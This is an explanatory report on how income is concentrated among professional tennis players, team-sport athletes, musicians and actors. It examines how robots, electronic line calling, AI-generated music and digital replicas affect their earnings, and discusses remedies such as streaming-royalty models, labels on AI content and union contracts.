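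Football outside the United States supports many more professionals. English football alone has 92 clubs in its top four divisions, and small clubs can win promotion without the approval of the bigger clubs' owners. FIFA, the sport's world governing body, has counted more than 120,000 male professionals, but many barely earn a living. When the players' union FIFPRO surveyed nearly 14,000 footballers in 54 countries in 2016, 45% earned less than $1,000 a month and 41% had experienced late payment.

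When organisers added events to the lowest tier of professional tennis in 2025, prize money per player hardly changed. That year 11,595 people played in 1,261 tournaments, up from 10,979 people and 1,200 tournaments a year earlier, according to the International Tennis Federation's *11,500 players, 1261 events* (2025). Total prize money rose by 8% to $31.6 million, but the number of players rose too, so the average per player only went from about $2,660 to about $2,700, before any travel costs.

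### Pay by rank in basketball and tennis

A basketball player on a standard NBA contract earns a salary, and his club pays for coaches, flights and hotels. Tennis players are self-employed, so they earn prize money by winning matches and pay for their own coaches, flights and hotels.

| | NBA, 2025–26 | Men's tennis, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest earner | $59.6 million (Stephen Curry) | $21.3 million (Carlos Alcaraz) |
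| Players above $1 million | About 450 | 88 |
| The 250th player | At least $1.27 million | At least $100,000 |
| Highest pay divided by the 250th player's | At most 47 | Up to 213 |

The figures for Alcaraz and the 88 players come from the ATP (2026), which runs the men's tennis tour, and exclude sponsorship. The 88 was a record, and the $100,000 is a minimum that the tour guarantees.

Tennis prize money rises steeply as players advance through a tournament. At the 2026 US Open, a player who lost in the first round of the singles earned $140,000. A quarter-finalist earned $780,000, a semi-finalist $1.45 million, the runner-up $2.8 million and the champion $5.5 million, so each of the last three wins roughly doubled the prize.

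*Towards a sustainable financial model for professional tennis players* (Balliauw, Verlinden and colleagues, 2017) discusses why organisers choose such a steep prize scale. Most people who follow tennis want to see only the best players, and a large jump in prize money gives those players a reason to keep trying in every round. In other economic models of contests, however, spreading the prizes more evenly gives weaker players something to play for, which makes the favourites work harder. A flatter scale might therefore also produce better tennis.

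Balliauw and colleagues also calculated the ranking at which a man covers his costs, using 2015 prize money and the expenses of Belgian players. Men ranked 101 to 250 earned an average of €124,818 after tax. One who hired his own coach spent about €96,800 on coaching, travel, hotels, food and equipment, which left €28,000. The average player ranked 251 to 500 earned €24,400 and spent about €91,500. The break-even ranking was between 183 and 233, depending on whether the player paid for everything himself or had help from an academy or the national federation. Women's prize money at the same rankings was 30% to 40% lower, so fewer of them broke even.

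Those figures leave out a little income from sponsors and club matches, and the much larger cost of the years of training before a player earned anything. *Beyond the Baseline* (Sohoubah, 2026) cites a 2025 study that included lifetime investment and put the break-even ranking at around 150. It also cites an estimate that about 400 people worldwide make a living from playing tennis, counting men, women and doubles specialists. The lowest tier alone has almost 30 times as many players.

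Tennis players care most about reaching the top 100, because it almost guarantees entry to the four Grand Slams, the biggest tournaments. Losing in the first round of the US Open now pays nearly four times what the average player ranked 251 to 500 earned, before tax, in all of 2015. A player quoted by Richey and Rodenberg (2025) complained that getting into the top 100 is harder than staying there, because bigger tournaments award more ranking points. He said a man in the top 100 could stay there with 15 wins and 25 defeats, while another with 45 wins and 25 defeats couldn't break in.

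Tennis players ranked below the top 100 can earn a sizeable income and keep little of it. According to *The struggles of tennis players outside world's top 100* (Vy Anh, 2025), Taro Daniel of Japan earned $180,000 in half of 2025 but spent nearly all of it on tax, travel and coaching.

### What the prize-money dispute changed

Leading tennis players began campaigning in March 2025 for a larger share of the Grand Slams' income. The tournaments pay about 15% of their revenue to players, who want 22% by 2030. Sohoubah puts the players' share at 17.5% for tennis as a whole, compared with 47% in the NFL, 50% in the NBA and 61% in football's Premier League. Tennis has no single employer and no union with the power to bargain for all players.

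In May 2026 the players complained that their share at Roland Garros had fallen from 15.5% in 2024 to a projected 14.9%, according to The National (2026). They then cut back their media appearances there. Wimbledon raised its prize money by 20% to £64.2 million, according to the Morning Star's *Wimbledon boosts prize fund after players' protest over pay* (2026). The US Open also raised its total by 20% and gave $2 million for player welfare, and the four tournaments agreed to set up a player council. The players ended their public campaign in September, and IANS's *Tennis players end 'public phase' of prize-money battle with grand slams* (2026) quotes their estimate that it had won them more than $30 million in extra prize money.

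The players did not get a fixed share of revenue, which the US Open's organisers rejected. The four tournaments' 2026 prize money adds up to about $347 million. If that is 15% of the tournaments' revenue, the 22% the players asked for would be about $508 million, so they have gained perhaps a fifth of the increase they wanted.

Top tennis players say they want higher prize money to help lower-ranked players. The US Open's 2026 increase partly did this, since total prize money rose by 20% and the champion's prize by only 10%. But over two years the champion's prize rose from $3.6 million to $5.5 million, which was faster than the total.

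The men's tour has helped lower-ranked players more directly. In 2025 it guaranteed at least $300,000 to anyone in the top 100, $200,000 to players ranked 101 to 175, and $100,000 to those ranked 176 to 250, according to the ATP (2024). If prize money falls short, the tour pays the difference. The scheme cost only a little over $2 million in 2025 because most players near the top already earn more than the minimum. The guarantee would leave a man ranked 240 with little after expenses, since $100,000 is about what the players in Balliauw and colleagues' study spent on a season. The tour also planned to expand its second tier from 216 tournaments to 265 in 2026, according to the ATP. That would give players near the break-even line more chances to earn, but playing more tournaments would also raise their travel costs.

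### Rules that spread the money

Several rules in American leagues limit what stars and rich clubs can do. A salary cap limits each club's wage bill, usually to a fixed share of league revenue divided by the number of clubs. Revenue sharing lets small clubs afford that wage bill, so a club in Green Bay, a city of about 107,000 people, can pay its players as much as one in New York. Minimum salaries raise the pay of the lowest-paid players. In a draft, clubs take turns choosing young players, usually with the weakest club going first, and each player can then negotiate only with the club that picked him.

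A salary cap on its own doesn't make pay more equal within a team. Dak Prescott, the Dallas quarterback, signed a contract in 2024 worth an average of $60 million a year, more than a fifth of the NFL's 2025 cap. The more he gets, the less is left under the cap for the other 52 players. The cap mainly keeps rich clubs from outspending poor ones, while limits on individual pay do more to hold down stars' salaries.

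Two rule changes show how these limits affect pay. In the 1997–98 season, Michael Jordan earned about $33 million, more than the NBA's team salary cap, under an exception for clubs re-signing their own players. The league introduced maximum individual salaries in 1999, and nobody earned more than Jordan had until 2017–18. The NFL began limiting pay for newly drafted players in 2011. The first pick in 2010, Sam Bradford, had signed for $78 million over six years. The first pick in 2011, Cam Newton, signed for $22 million over four, less than half of Bradford's pay per year. Because the players' total share of revenue was fixed separately, much of the saving could go to older players.

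Major League Baseball has minimum pay and a tax on high wage bills but has had no salary cap, so it offers a rough comparison with capped leagues. Its average salary passed $5 million for the first time in 2025, according to the Associated Press. The stars earned more, but the median salary fell from $1.65 million in 2015 to $1.35 million in 2025. The missing cap isn't the only possible cause, because clubs also control a young player's pay for about six years before he can choose his employer, and they have been using more young players.

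Comparing whole sports is less reliable because the figures can cover different groups of players. Balliauw and colleagues calculated a Gini coefficient of 0.95 for prize money in men's tennis, against 0.5 to 0.6 for the NBA. The tennis figure covers every man who won any prize money that year, while the NBA figure covers only players in the league. Golf's PGA Tour also had a coefficient of 0.5 to 0.6, despite having no salary cap or club wages, so much of the difference between tennis and the NBA probably comes from who is counted.

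These rules can also hold down players' pay. The Premier League has no draft and no American-style cap, and its players get a larger share of revenue than those in the NFL or NBA. A draft lowers young players' pay by removing rival bidders. The National Women's Soccer League abolished its draft in 2024. The rules divide money more evenly among players already in the league, but they create few new places.

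### Robots that run and cameras that judge

Robots can now outrun people over 100 and 400 metres. At the second World Humanoid Robot Games, in Beijing in August 2026, the robot Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds and 400 metres in 38.15, according to People's Daily's *A closer look at second World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026). Usain Bolt's best 100 metres was 9.58 seconds, and Wayde van Niekerk's best 400 was 43.03. At the first Games, a year earlier, the best 400-metre time for a large robot was 1 minute 28 seconds, according to Zhang, Tao and Sun (2026), in *Games close, China's humanoid robots race on*. The 2026 Games also included football, and had 666 teams and 2,056 robots, up from 280 teams and just over 500 robots the year before.

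There is much less evidence about audiences. Tickets for the first Games cost between 128 and 580 yuan, or about $18 to $81, so some people will pay to watch robots compete. Part of the attraction is seeing how quickly the robots improve. That appeal may fade, as it did for computer chess once engines had beaten the best human players. Companies also enter to advertise their robots, so the Games could continue without a large paying audience. The men's tennis tour drew a record 5.55 million spectators in 2025, but nobody has yet offered a good version of robot tennis, so this doesn't show whether people would choose it.

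Cameras now make the line calls at every event on the men's tennis tour. Wimbledon replaced its line judges in 2025 after 147 years, keeping some of the roughly 300 as assistants. Spectators don't come to watch line judges, so in Susskind's terms they care only about the outcome of the work, a correct call.

At Wimbledon in 2025, an operator switched off part of the camera line-calling system by mistake, and it missed several calls in a match between Sonay Kartal and Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova. Roland Garros kept its line judges in 2026, partly because a ball leaves a mark on clay that an umpire can check.

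Human umpires still call balls and strikes in MLB, but since the 2026 season players have been able to challenge a limited number of calls, which a camera system decides. Officiating has never paid well, with a median of $38,820 in 2024, but it gave people who weren't good enough to play a way to stay in the sport. Many chair umpires in tennis started as line judges, so the sport will need another way to train them as electronic line calling replaces line judges.

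## What is AI doing to musicians' incomes?

Machines began replacing musicians more than a century ago. Thomas Edison invented the phonograph in 1877, and recordings went on sale before the end of the century. In 1895 the American inventor Edwin Votey built the player piano, which used air pressure to press the keys according to patterns punched in paper rolls, so it needed only somebody to pump the pedals. Musicians lost work most suddenly after 1927, when *The Jazz Singer*, the first full-length film with synchronised singing and speech, helped persuade cinemas that they could do without the musicians who accompanied silent films.

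A musicians' union set up the Music Defense League, which spent hundreds of thousands of dollars campaigning against "canned music". Some of its advertisements showed robots taking musicians' jobs. The campaign failed, and cinemas stopped employing musicians.

### More musicians, but fewer per head

The economist Adam Ozimek finds this history encouraging. In *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, an essay published by the Economic Innovation Group, the think tank where he works, he points out that hotels still hire pianists and bars still pay bands, even bad ones. More than 200,000 people in the United States now work as musicians or composers, more than at any time since 1850. One reader replied that since 1900 the population has grown more than four and a half times and the number of musicians only two and a half times, so there are about half as many musicians per person.

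Old census reports support both figures, with one complication.

| Year | Musicians counted | US population | Per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 92,000 | 76 million | 12 |
| 1910 | 139,000 | 92 million | 15 |
| 1930 | 165,000 | 123 million | 13 |
| Today | 200,000 to 230,000 | 342 million | 6 to 7 |

The early censuses counted music teachers together with musicians, while modern surveys put most private music teachers in a different category. More than half of the people counted in 1900 were women, and many of these women probably taught, since few bands or orchestras hired women then. The number of performers per head has fallen by about a fifth since 1900 if a third of the people counted that year were teachers, but has hardly fallen if half were. The table shows that musicians and music teachers were slightly more common in 1930 than in 1900, after three decades of phonographs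 and player pianos, and became less common only later.

Ozimek asks whether a machine that can do a job eliminates that job, which a simple count can answer. His critics ask what share of the population could live from such work, so they divide by population. Their measure is more useful for an economy in which AI does most other work, although the true fall in performers is probably well under half.

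Ozimek thinks live music is a normal good, meaning that people buy more of it as they get richer. One of the Economic Innovation Group's readers asked how that could be true when Americans have become many times richer since 1900 yet employ fewer musicians per head. Another reader answered that richer people have bought more live music than poorer people in every period, but recordings reduced everybody's demand for it. Similarly, horses were a normal good in 1880 and still are, but there are far fewer of them now. The first reader replied that this concedes the point, because AI is also a new technology that could replace people. That is a good reply, because rising incomes help musicians only if they raise demand faster than machines reduce it. Ozimek accepts, in the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Human Touch* (2026), that the cinema musicians were right to fear for their jobs.

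None of these counts shows what musicians earn. For recorded music, that now depends mostly on how streaming services divide their money.

### How a streaming service divides its money

Spotify and Apple Music put their revenue from subscriptions and advertising into a pool, keep a share for themselves, and pay out the rest according to each act's share of all plays. The industry calls this the pro-rata model:

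an act's pay = money paid out × (the act's streams ÷ all streams)

Suppose a streaming service pays out $1 million a month for 250 million streams, all of tracks made by people. Each stream is worth 0.4 cents, so a musician with 1 million streams generates $4,000. AI tracks could then be added to the service in several ways.

| | Paid out | Human streams | AI streams | Value of a stream | The musician's month |
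|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI tracks | $1 million | 250 million | 0 | 0.40 cents | $4,000 |
| AI tracks that nobody plays | $1 million | 250 million | 0 | 0.40 cents | $4,000 |
| Listeners switch a tenth of their plays to AI | $1 million | 225 million | 25 million | 0.40 cents | $3,600 |
| AI plays come on top of human ones | $1 million | 250 million | 25 million | 0.36 cents | $3,636 |
| AI music also brings in 10% more money | $1.1 million | 250 million | 25 million | 0.40 cents | $4,000 |

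When AI brings in no new money, human musicians as a group lose a share of their streaming income equal to AI's share of paid streams, which is 10% in the third row and 9.1% in the fourth. The number of AI tracks in the catalogue does not by itself affect this loss, so the large upload figures in the news are a poor guide to what musicians have lost.

### How much of the money AI tracks take

The French service Deezer publishes the most detailed figures. It receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). These tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams, and Deezer found that up to 85% of those streams in 2025 were fraudulent. It does not pay royalties on streams it identifies as fraudulent. If the same proportion is fraudulent now, AI tracks account for 0.15% to 0.45% of paid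 streams, and the musician in the example would lose at most $18 of her $4,000.

In most of the fraud, software plays the fraudster's own tracks. Spotify counts a play after 30 seconds, so an account that runs day and night can produce 86,400 streams a month. At 0.4 cents each, they are worth about $346, while a subscription costs little more than $10. Millions of plays of a single unknown song would look suspicious, so the fraudster spreads the plays over a huge number of songs, which AI can supply cheaply. A musician in North Carolina pleaded guilty this year to a scheme that used hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs, according to the law firm Venable (2026). Fake plays that a service fails to detect take money from human musicians just as real ones do.

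Honest uploaders also risk little money. Hypebot's *TIDAL Figured Out AI Was the Problem* (2026), an opinion article, reports that one uploader released 60,000 tracks and that making a track costs under two cents, which five plays would cover.

AI's share of listening is small but growing. At one point in 2025, AI tracks made up 28% of new music on Deezer and about 0.5% of streams, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Nearly a third of all tracks uploaded to Deezer*. Their share of streams has at least doubled since then.

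Almost nobody plays AI music, and Hypebot's article argues that this shows listeners are rejecting it. The streaming service TIDAL found that 96% of its AI tracks had no plays over three months. But most human uploaders are obscure too. About 13 million people have put at least one track on Spotify, and only 303,200 acts generated more than $1,000 there in 2025. Streaming services also keep much AI music away from listeners. Deezer leaves it out of all recommendations, and Spotify removed 50 million AI tracks from its recommendations in October. Listeners might well have accepted some of those tracks, because 97% of people in a Deezer-commissioned survey couldn't tell two AI songs from a human one.

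Streaming services may also have a reason to promote music that costs them less. In *Harper's Magazine* in January 2025, the journalist Liz Pelly reported that Spotify had deals with production companies for such music, and that employees worked to place it on the service's playlists. By her account, people who make background music were losing streams to cheaper suppliers before AI tracks arrived in large numbers. A service that could generate this music itself would save even more.

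CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, forecasts much larger losses. Its study with the consultancy PMP Strategy estimated that AI puts nearly 25% of music creators' revenue, up to €4 billion, at risk by 2028. CISAC's members have an interest in publicising the threat, and present figures are far below that level. But songwriters and composers also earn money outside streaming, such as from music for adverts, where the client may not care who wrote the tune.

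### What Spotify pays by rank

Each March, Spotify publishes the number of acts that generated more than certain amounts of money. The figures for 2025 come from Music Business Worldwide's *80 artists generated $10M+ each from Spotify last year* (2026).

| Royalties generated in the year | Acts in 2017 | Acts in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| More than $1,000 | 91,200 | 303,200 |
| More than $10,000 | 23,400 | 81,100 |
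| More than $100,000 | 4,300 | 13,800 |
| More than $1 million | 460 | 1,540 |
| More than $5 million | 50 | 230 |
| More than $10 million | 10 | 80 |

The 1,540 acts in the top three rows each generated more than $1 million. Even if each had generated only the minimum for its row, together they would have generated $2.9 billion, about a quarter of the $11 billion Spotify paid out.

The money goes first to record labels, distributors and publishers, and Spotify doesn't know how much of it reaches the musicians. Spotify says it provides about 30% of the world's recorded-music revenue, so an act that generates $30,000 there probably generates about $100,000 from all recordings. If it keeps half, it has $50,000. The table suggests that perhaps 35,000 acts worldwide generate at least $30,000 on Spotify. Spotify estimates that about 250,000 acts are professional or trying to be, so roughly one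 in seven could live from recordings alone, and fewer if they are bands that have to split the money.

Spotify revenue has grown for lower-ranked acts as well as for stars. The number of acts above $10 million has grown fastest, but Spotify (2026) also reports that the act ranked 100,000th generated $7,300 in 2025, up from about $350 in 2015. That twentyfold rise was about three times as fast as the growth for the act ranked tenth. Over the same decade, listeners moved from CDs and downloads to streaming, so part of the rise replaced income that musicians used to get from other sources.

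So far, these figures show no visible effect from AI. Nearly 1,400 more acts passed $100,000 in 2025 than in 2024, even though Hypebot reports that AI tracks rose from under 1% of Spotify's weekly new releases in January 2024 to 40% by November 2025. Spotify chooses which figures to publish and has an interest in showing growth. The thresholds are also not adjusted for inflation, and individual musicians could have lost income while the totals rose.

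### AI acts in the charts and under contract

AI acts earn little compared with human stars. Kapwing, an AI editing company, estimates that the ten biggest AI acts on Spotify have earned a combined $2.38 million from about 595 million streams, according to Paste Magazine. In 2025 alone, 230 human acts each generated more than twice that.

Some AI acts have signed contracts. Xania Monet is the persona of Telisha Jones, who writes lyrics and turns them into songs with the AI music generator Suno. In late 2025 she signed with Hallwood Media after offers of up to $3 million, according to *AI Artists Just Crashed the Billboard Charts*, a blog post by One More Shot, a company that sells AI services. Another AI act, Breaking Rust, reached number one on Billboard's country downloads chart, which is easier to top than a streaming chart because few people still buy downloads.

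In 2026 an Australian producer made a cover of Madonna's "Like a Prayer" with AI-generated vocals and drums. It reached number two on the Australian singles chart in May and spent 16 weeks in the top 20 (McGuirk, 2026, *Australia's music industry bans AI-generated tracks from official charts*). Songwriters normally still get paid for a cover, but the producer didn't have to pay a singer or a drummer, so AI covers of this kind shift money from performers to producers.

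The record industry responded with rules on which tracks can appear in the charts. Under principles announced by IFPI (2026), which represents record companies worldwide, a track made with AI can enter an official chart only if it is substantially human made, the AI service used was lawful and there is no suspicion of manipulated plays. Australia's version requires people to have written the song and performed the lead vocal and main instruments. The rules don't change royalties directly, but they keep tracks that fail these tests out of a list that many listeners and radio stations use to choose music. That matters if visible popularity attracts more listeners, as it did in the music-download experiments.

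Licensed AI tools may help famous musicians more than others. In May, Spotify and Universal Music Group announced a deal that will let users create AI covers and remixes, according to The Music Network. Spotify plans to launch the tool in early 2027 and is considering a price of $4 to $5 a month, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify plans Q1 2027 launch for AI covers and remixes tool* (2026). People will mostly want to remix songs they already know, so if payments follow use, most of the money will go to musicians who are already popular. Time spent on new versions of hits also leaves less time for unknown bands.

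### Who earns from concerts

Concert revenue is highly concentrated, which may disappoint the many musicians who hope that ticket sales, which AI can't dilute, will make up for what they lose from recordings. *Scaling peaks*, an extract from the economist Alan Krueger's 2019 book *Rockonomics*, reports that the top 1% of performers took 26% of concert revenue in 1982 and 60% in 2017, when the top 5% took 85%.

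The economist Alfred Marshall observed in the nineteenth century that only so many people could hear the opera singer Elizabeth Billington. Loudspeakers and video screens have since raised that limit to the size of a stadium.

Krueger had earlier estimated the top 1%'s share at 56% in 2003, so nearly all of the increase came before streaming and AI. The share going to musicians outside the top 5% fell from 38% in 1982 to 15% in 2017, so total revenue had to grow about two and a half times for them to earn as much as a group as they had before.

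Krueger's series stops in 2017, so the top 1%'s share today is uncertain. The trade magazine Pollstar estimates that the world's 100 highest-grossing tours took $9.5 billion in 2024, compared with about $5.5 billion in 2019. In 2023 Taylor Swift's tour alone took about $1.04 billion, or 11% of that year's total for the top 100. These figures leave out smaller tours, so they can't show whether the top 1% now takes more than 60% of all concert revenue.

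Krueger's percentages are based on ticketed concerts that promoters reported, so they miss most weddings, bar gigs and private parties, which provide much of the middle tier's income. One reader in the dispute over Ozimek's essay says that house concerts and private events make the difference between part-time and full-time work for some of her musician friends.

Ticketed shows in small venues pay modestly even when they go well. Suppose a band of four sells 150 tickets at $20 and keeps $2,000 of the $3,000 after the venue's costs. Each member gets $500 and still has to pay for petrol, hotels and equipment. A hundred such shows a year would bring each of them $50,000 before those expenses, which is a living, but most bands can't fill a room every third or fourth night. The band could charge more or play bigger rooms if it became better known, but then it would be competing with acts that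 are already famous.

Live work protects some middle-income musicians, mainly those who play at private events or have a loyal following, but most ticket money goes to the highest earners. AI probably affects live work less than recording, because bar owners could already replace a band with a playlist for almost nothing, and some still hire bands. The larger risk is that composers and session players who lose studio work will look for gigs, and more bands competing for the same bars would push fees down.

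### Labels, thresholds and other remedies

The simplest remedy is to tell listeners what they are hearing. In July 2026 IFPI, the Grammys, the performers' union SAG-AFTRA and several other bodies introduced two voluntary labels, "AI-Generated" and "AI-Assisted", according to ARIA (2026), the Australian recording industry's association. Labels affect musicians' incomes only if listeners act on them, and in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment customers paid as much for the AI's computer games when they knew who had designed them. Deezer plans to add a switch before the end of the year that removes AI music from search results, and 45% of streaming users in its survey said they would like to filter out such music. The number who use the switch will be better evidence of that demand than the survey.

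Keeping AI tracks out of recommendations probably protects musicians' incomes more than labelling them does, because it also affects listeners who don't care whether music is AI-made. This approach depends on software that can recognise AI music, and a human musician could lose part of her audience if the software makes a mistake. Tracks that mix human and machine work are harder to classify. Australia's chart rules now let musicians contest a decision and submit evidence of how they made a recording (ARIA, 2026).

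TIDAL went further, labelling fully AI-generated tracks and ending royalties on them from 15 July, according to The Fader's *Tidal cracked down on AI music. Here’s how other streaming platforms compare* (2026). Over the next few months, AI tracks still made up more than 43% of what it received. It will ban them from 9 December and delete about 29 million, according to Landymore's *Tidal Bans AI Music, Moves to Delete 29 Million Slop Songs* (2026). Uploads probably continued because distributors send each track to many services at once, so an uploader whom TIDAL refuses to pay can still earn from Spotify. Musicians will gain little from the deletion, since the AI tracks had almost no plays and TIDAL had already stopped paying for them.

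Since 2024, Spotify has paid recording royalties only on tracks with at least 1,000 streams in the past 12 months. This rule stops people from earning royalties by uploading, for example, 60,000 tracks that get five plays each. It doesn't stop an AI act with millions of real listeners from earning them, and it also costs small human musicians money. Someone with 50 songs that get 900 plays each would lose about $180 a year. Spotify shares that money among tracks above the threshold, so the rule shifts income slightly towards more popular acts.

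The user-centric model changes the formula so that each subscriber's royalties go only to the artists that subscriber plays. Suppose two subscribers each put $7 a month into royalties. Ann streams a jazz trio's tracks 100 times. Ben leaves AI-generated study music on and streams 900 tracks, all from one uploader. Under the pro-rata model, the trio receives a tenth of the $14, or $1.40, and the uploader gets $12.60, some of which came from Ann. Under the user-centric model, Ann's $7 goes to the trio and Ben's to the uploader. The fake account that could draw $346 a month would bring its owner no more than its own subscription paid into royalties, so this kind of fraud would lose money.

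The user-centric model would do much less for the average struggling musician. France's national music centre modelled the change in 2021 and found that the ten biggest acts would lose about 17% of their streaming income. Acts ranked below 10,000th would gain about 5% on average, but most of them earn so little that this would add only a few euros a year. Classical music would gain and rap would lose, because rap fans tend to play more tracks. SoundCloud has paid some independent musicians this way since 2021, but the largest services have not switched.

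All these rules divide the same money differently. If human musicians have lost less than half a percent of streaming income to AI, as Deezer's figures suggest, then even a perfect ban would return less than half a percent. The Living Wage for Musicians Act, a bill that the group United Musicians and Allied Workers helped draft, would add new money through a fund that pays musicians directly until they receive at least one cent per stream. At that rate, a solo musician would need 5 million streams a year to earn $50,000. At 0.4 cents per stream, she would need 12.5 million, even if she kept all of it. Subscribers or streaming companies would have to pay the extra. Members of the US House of Representatives reintroduced the bill in autumn 2025, and by early 2026 it had not left committee, according to Media Confidential (2026).

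## What is AI doing to actors' work?

Most actors are paid by the day or the episode, unlike musicians on streaming services, who earn a little each time somebody plays a song. AI therefore affects actors mainly by changing how many days' work producers need to buy. Even before AI, there wasn't enough work for all the actors who wanted it.

### Who earns a living from acting

SAG-AFTRA, the main American union for screen performers, has more than 160,000 members. Its health plan gives a rough measure of how many work regularly, because members qualify through their earnings on union jobs. The threshold for 2026 is $28,090, or about $540 a week, according to SAG-AFTRA Health Plan's *SAG-AFTRA Health Benefits*. Members can also qualify with 108 days' work at minimum rates.

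Sean Astin, the union's president, said in November that "a substantial majority" of members don't qualify for its health plan, according to Inquisitr's *SAG-AFTRA board creates universal healthcare task force* (2026). The more exact figures come from weaker sources. The World Socialist Web Site (2026), which opposes the union's leadership, puts the eligible share at 14%. Hudson (2026), in *Hollywood Actors Losing Health Insurance Make Desperate Public Pleas*, cites an estimate by the trade paper Variety that about 90% of actors have no cover from the plan. These figures suggest that 16,000 to 22,000 members qualify. Many of the rest have another career, so a full-time actor is more likely to qualify than these shares imply. But the $28,090 earnings threshold is hardly enough to live on in Los Angeles, so fewer people make a living from acting than qualify for the plan.

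At union minimum pay, the amount of work needed to reach the threshold varies widely. Hudson gives the rates for speaking parts, and the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) gives the episode rates.

| Work | Minimum pay | Work needed to earn $28,090 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra | About $230 a day | 122 days |
| Speaking part, low-budget film | $256 a day | 110 days |
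| Speaking part, film costing $2 million or more | $1,283 a day | 22 days |
| Guest role in a half-hour series | $12,889 an episode | 3 episodes |
| Larger supporting role in a half-hour series | $19,846 an episode | 2 episodes |

An actor can therefore miss out on insurance by a few days of work. Hudson reports that Jack Haven was about $4,000 short of the 2027 threshold, a gap that four days of speaking work on a well-funded film would close. The threshold and minimum pay will both rise by 3% a year until 2030, so an actor on the minimum of $1,283 a day will still need 22 days of work to qualify.

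Leads earn far more than most actors. Regulars in half-hour series lose certain protections and bargain for themselves when their pay exceeds a threshold, which the 2026 contract raises to $70,000 an episode. Forbes estimated that Dwayne Johnson earned $88 million in 2024, as much as 3,100 people earning just enough to qualify for the health plan.

Actors in the middle of the profession combine income from guest roles, adverts, voice work and residuals, which are payments for the reuse of their earlier work. Astin has said that residuals used to support actors between jobs and that streaming badly weakened this source of income. After the 2023 strike, the union won a bonus for actors in the most-watched streaming shows. About 700 people will share the first payout of $1.5 million, according to Фильм Про's *Менее 1% членов SAG-AFTRA получат бонусы за успехи стриминговых проектов*. That averages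 a little over $2,000 each.

Acting work has been getting scarcer. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, is reportedly removing thousands of members who are at least 18 months behind on their dues, according to The A.V. Club's *SAG-AFTRA reportedly drops thousands of entertainers*. Studios cut back after the streaming boom ended and moved a lot of filming abroad, so most of the decline should not be blamed on AI. Makridis also found no fall in the earnings of AI-exposed artists up to 2024.

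### Crowds and dubbing

Film-makers have filled stadiums and battlefields with computer-generated people for decades, and AI makes the technique cheap enough for ordinary television. The worry during the 2023 strike was that a studio could scan an extra's body, pay for one day and use the scan for ever. GZERO Media's *Deal struck for digital Hollywood* pointed out that this threatened extras most, while firms were already helping famous actors to make money from their likenesses. Producers no longer need a scan, since they can build a replica from the footage they shoot for the film.

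A studio that digitally copies an extra may pay her a fee, but it pays nothing to the people it would otherwise have hired to stand beside her. Losing this work can also make it harder for beginners to join the union, because three days as an extra on union terms is one of the main ways to qualify. Without membership, it is hard to get a speaking part in a large production.

In dubbing, the actors who lose work are in other countries. German, French and Italian audiences are used to hearing Hollywood films in local voices, and an AI system can now turn the original actor's own voice into German. The US contract has let studios do this without asking the original actor, but they will need consent for films and shows that start shooting from July 2027. A star can charge for that consent. An actor with three lines will probably agree, since a studio can easily hire someone else. The German actor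 who would have spoken those lines has no say under the American contract.

### Cloned voices and dead actors

Some famous actors now earn money from their voices without entering a studio. Michael Caine and Matthew McConaughey both made deals in 2025 with ElevenLabs, a company that clones voices. But two little-known American voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, sued the company Lovo, alleging that it had paid them $1,200 and $400 for recordings under false pretences and then sold clones of their voices. In July 2025 a federal judge threw out much of the case but let their contract claims and some others go ahead.

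An AI copy of James Earl Jones's voice has competed with the actors who earned money by sounding like him. Jones, who voiced Darth Vader in the *Star Wars* films, died in 2024. In 2025, with his family's approval, the video game Fortnite introduced a Vader who talked to players in an AI version of Jones's voice. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, complained that the game's makers had not bargained over the replacement, and noted that some of its members had previously imitated Jones in video games.

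Digitally recreating a dead actor can still create work for a living one. *Alien: Romulus* (2024) used the likeness of Ian Holm, who died in 2020, with his estate's permission, but Daniel Betts performed the role underneath the digital face. As the software improves, producers may still need an estate's permission but no longer need an actor like Betts.

### One actor in place of ten

A digital replica lets a star appear on several sets at once, which can concentrate pay among stars even when the rules are generous. For example, SAG-AFTRA says its 2025 advertising contract requires advertisers to get a performer's informed consent before generating a new performance with a replica, and to pay one and a half times the usual session fee plus the normal fees for using the advert.

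Suppose a brand wants ten adverts and the session fee is $800. If it hires ten actors, it pays $8,000 in session fees. If it films one actor and generates the other nine adverts from a replica, it pays that actor $800 plus $1,200 for each generated advert, or $11,600 in total. Actors as a group earn 45% more, but all of it goes to one person instead of ten. The brand may still save money, because it avoids nine days of crew, studio hire and travel.

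This can happen even if the person in the adverts isn't famous, but fame makes it more likely, because a brand choosing one face for ten adverts will want one that people know. There is probably a limit, because brands pay stars partly to keep them out of rivals' adverts. If a star sells her replica to everybody, each sale will be worth less.

### Performers who don't exist

An actor can refuse to be replicated or ask for money, but a wholly synthetic performer resembles no identifiable person, so nobody receives a fee. The best-known example is Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated young woman introduced in 2025 by the Dutch actor and producer Eline Van der Velden, who said talent agents were interested. SAG-AFTRA replied that Norwood was a character generated by a computer program using the work of real performers who had neither agreed nor been paid.

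Norwood attracted attention because she seemed to threaten leading roles, but producers can save money most easily on parts that audiences don't expect a well-known actor to play. In June 2025 the betting company Kalshi ran an advert during the NBA Finals with an entirely AI-generated cast. Its maker said it cost about $2,000, less than the session fees for three union actors.

### What the unions have won

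SAG-AFTRA's members struck for 118 days in 2023, and AI was among the main disputes. The settlement allowed studios to make digital replicas of actors, with conditions. According to SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Principal Basics* (2024), the studio owns a replica made on one of its productions but can't use it without the performer's consent and, in most cases, further payment. For new scenes, the studio pays for roughly the number of days the actor would have worked in person. This removes most of the saving on wages, though the studio still saves on sets and time.

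The next contract, with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the studios and streaming services, runs from July 2026 to June 2030. Members approved it with 91.42% of the votes (SAG-AFTRA, *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension*, 2026), but only about 19% of eligible members voted (Dalton, *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, Associated Press, 2026). Minimum pay rises by 3% a year, which is less than current inflation.

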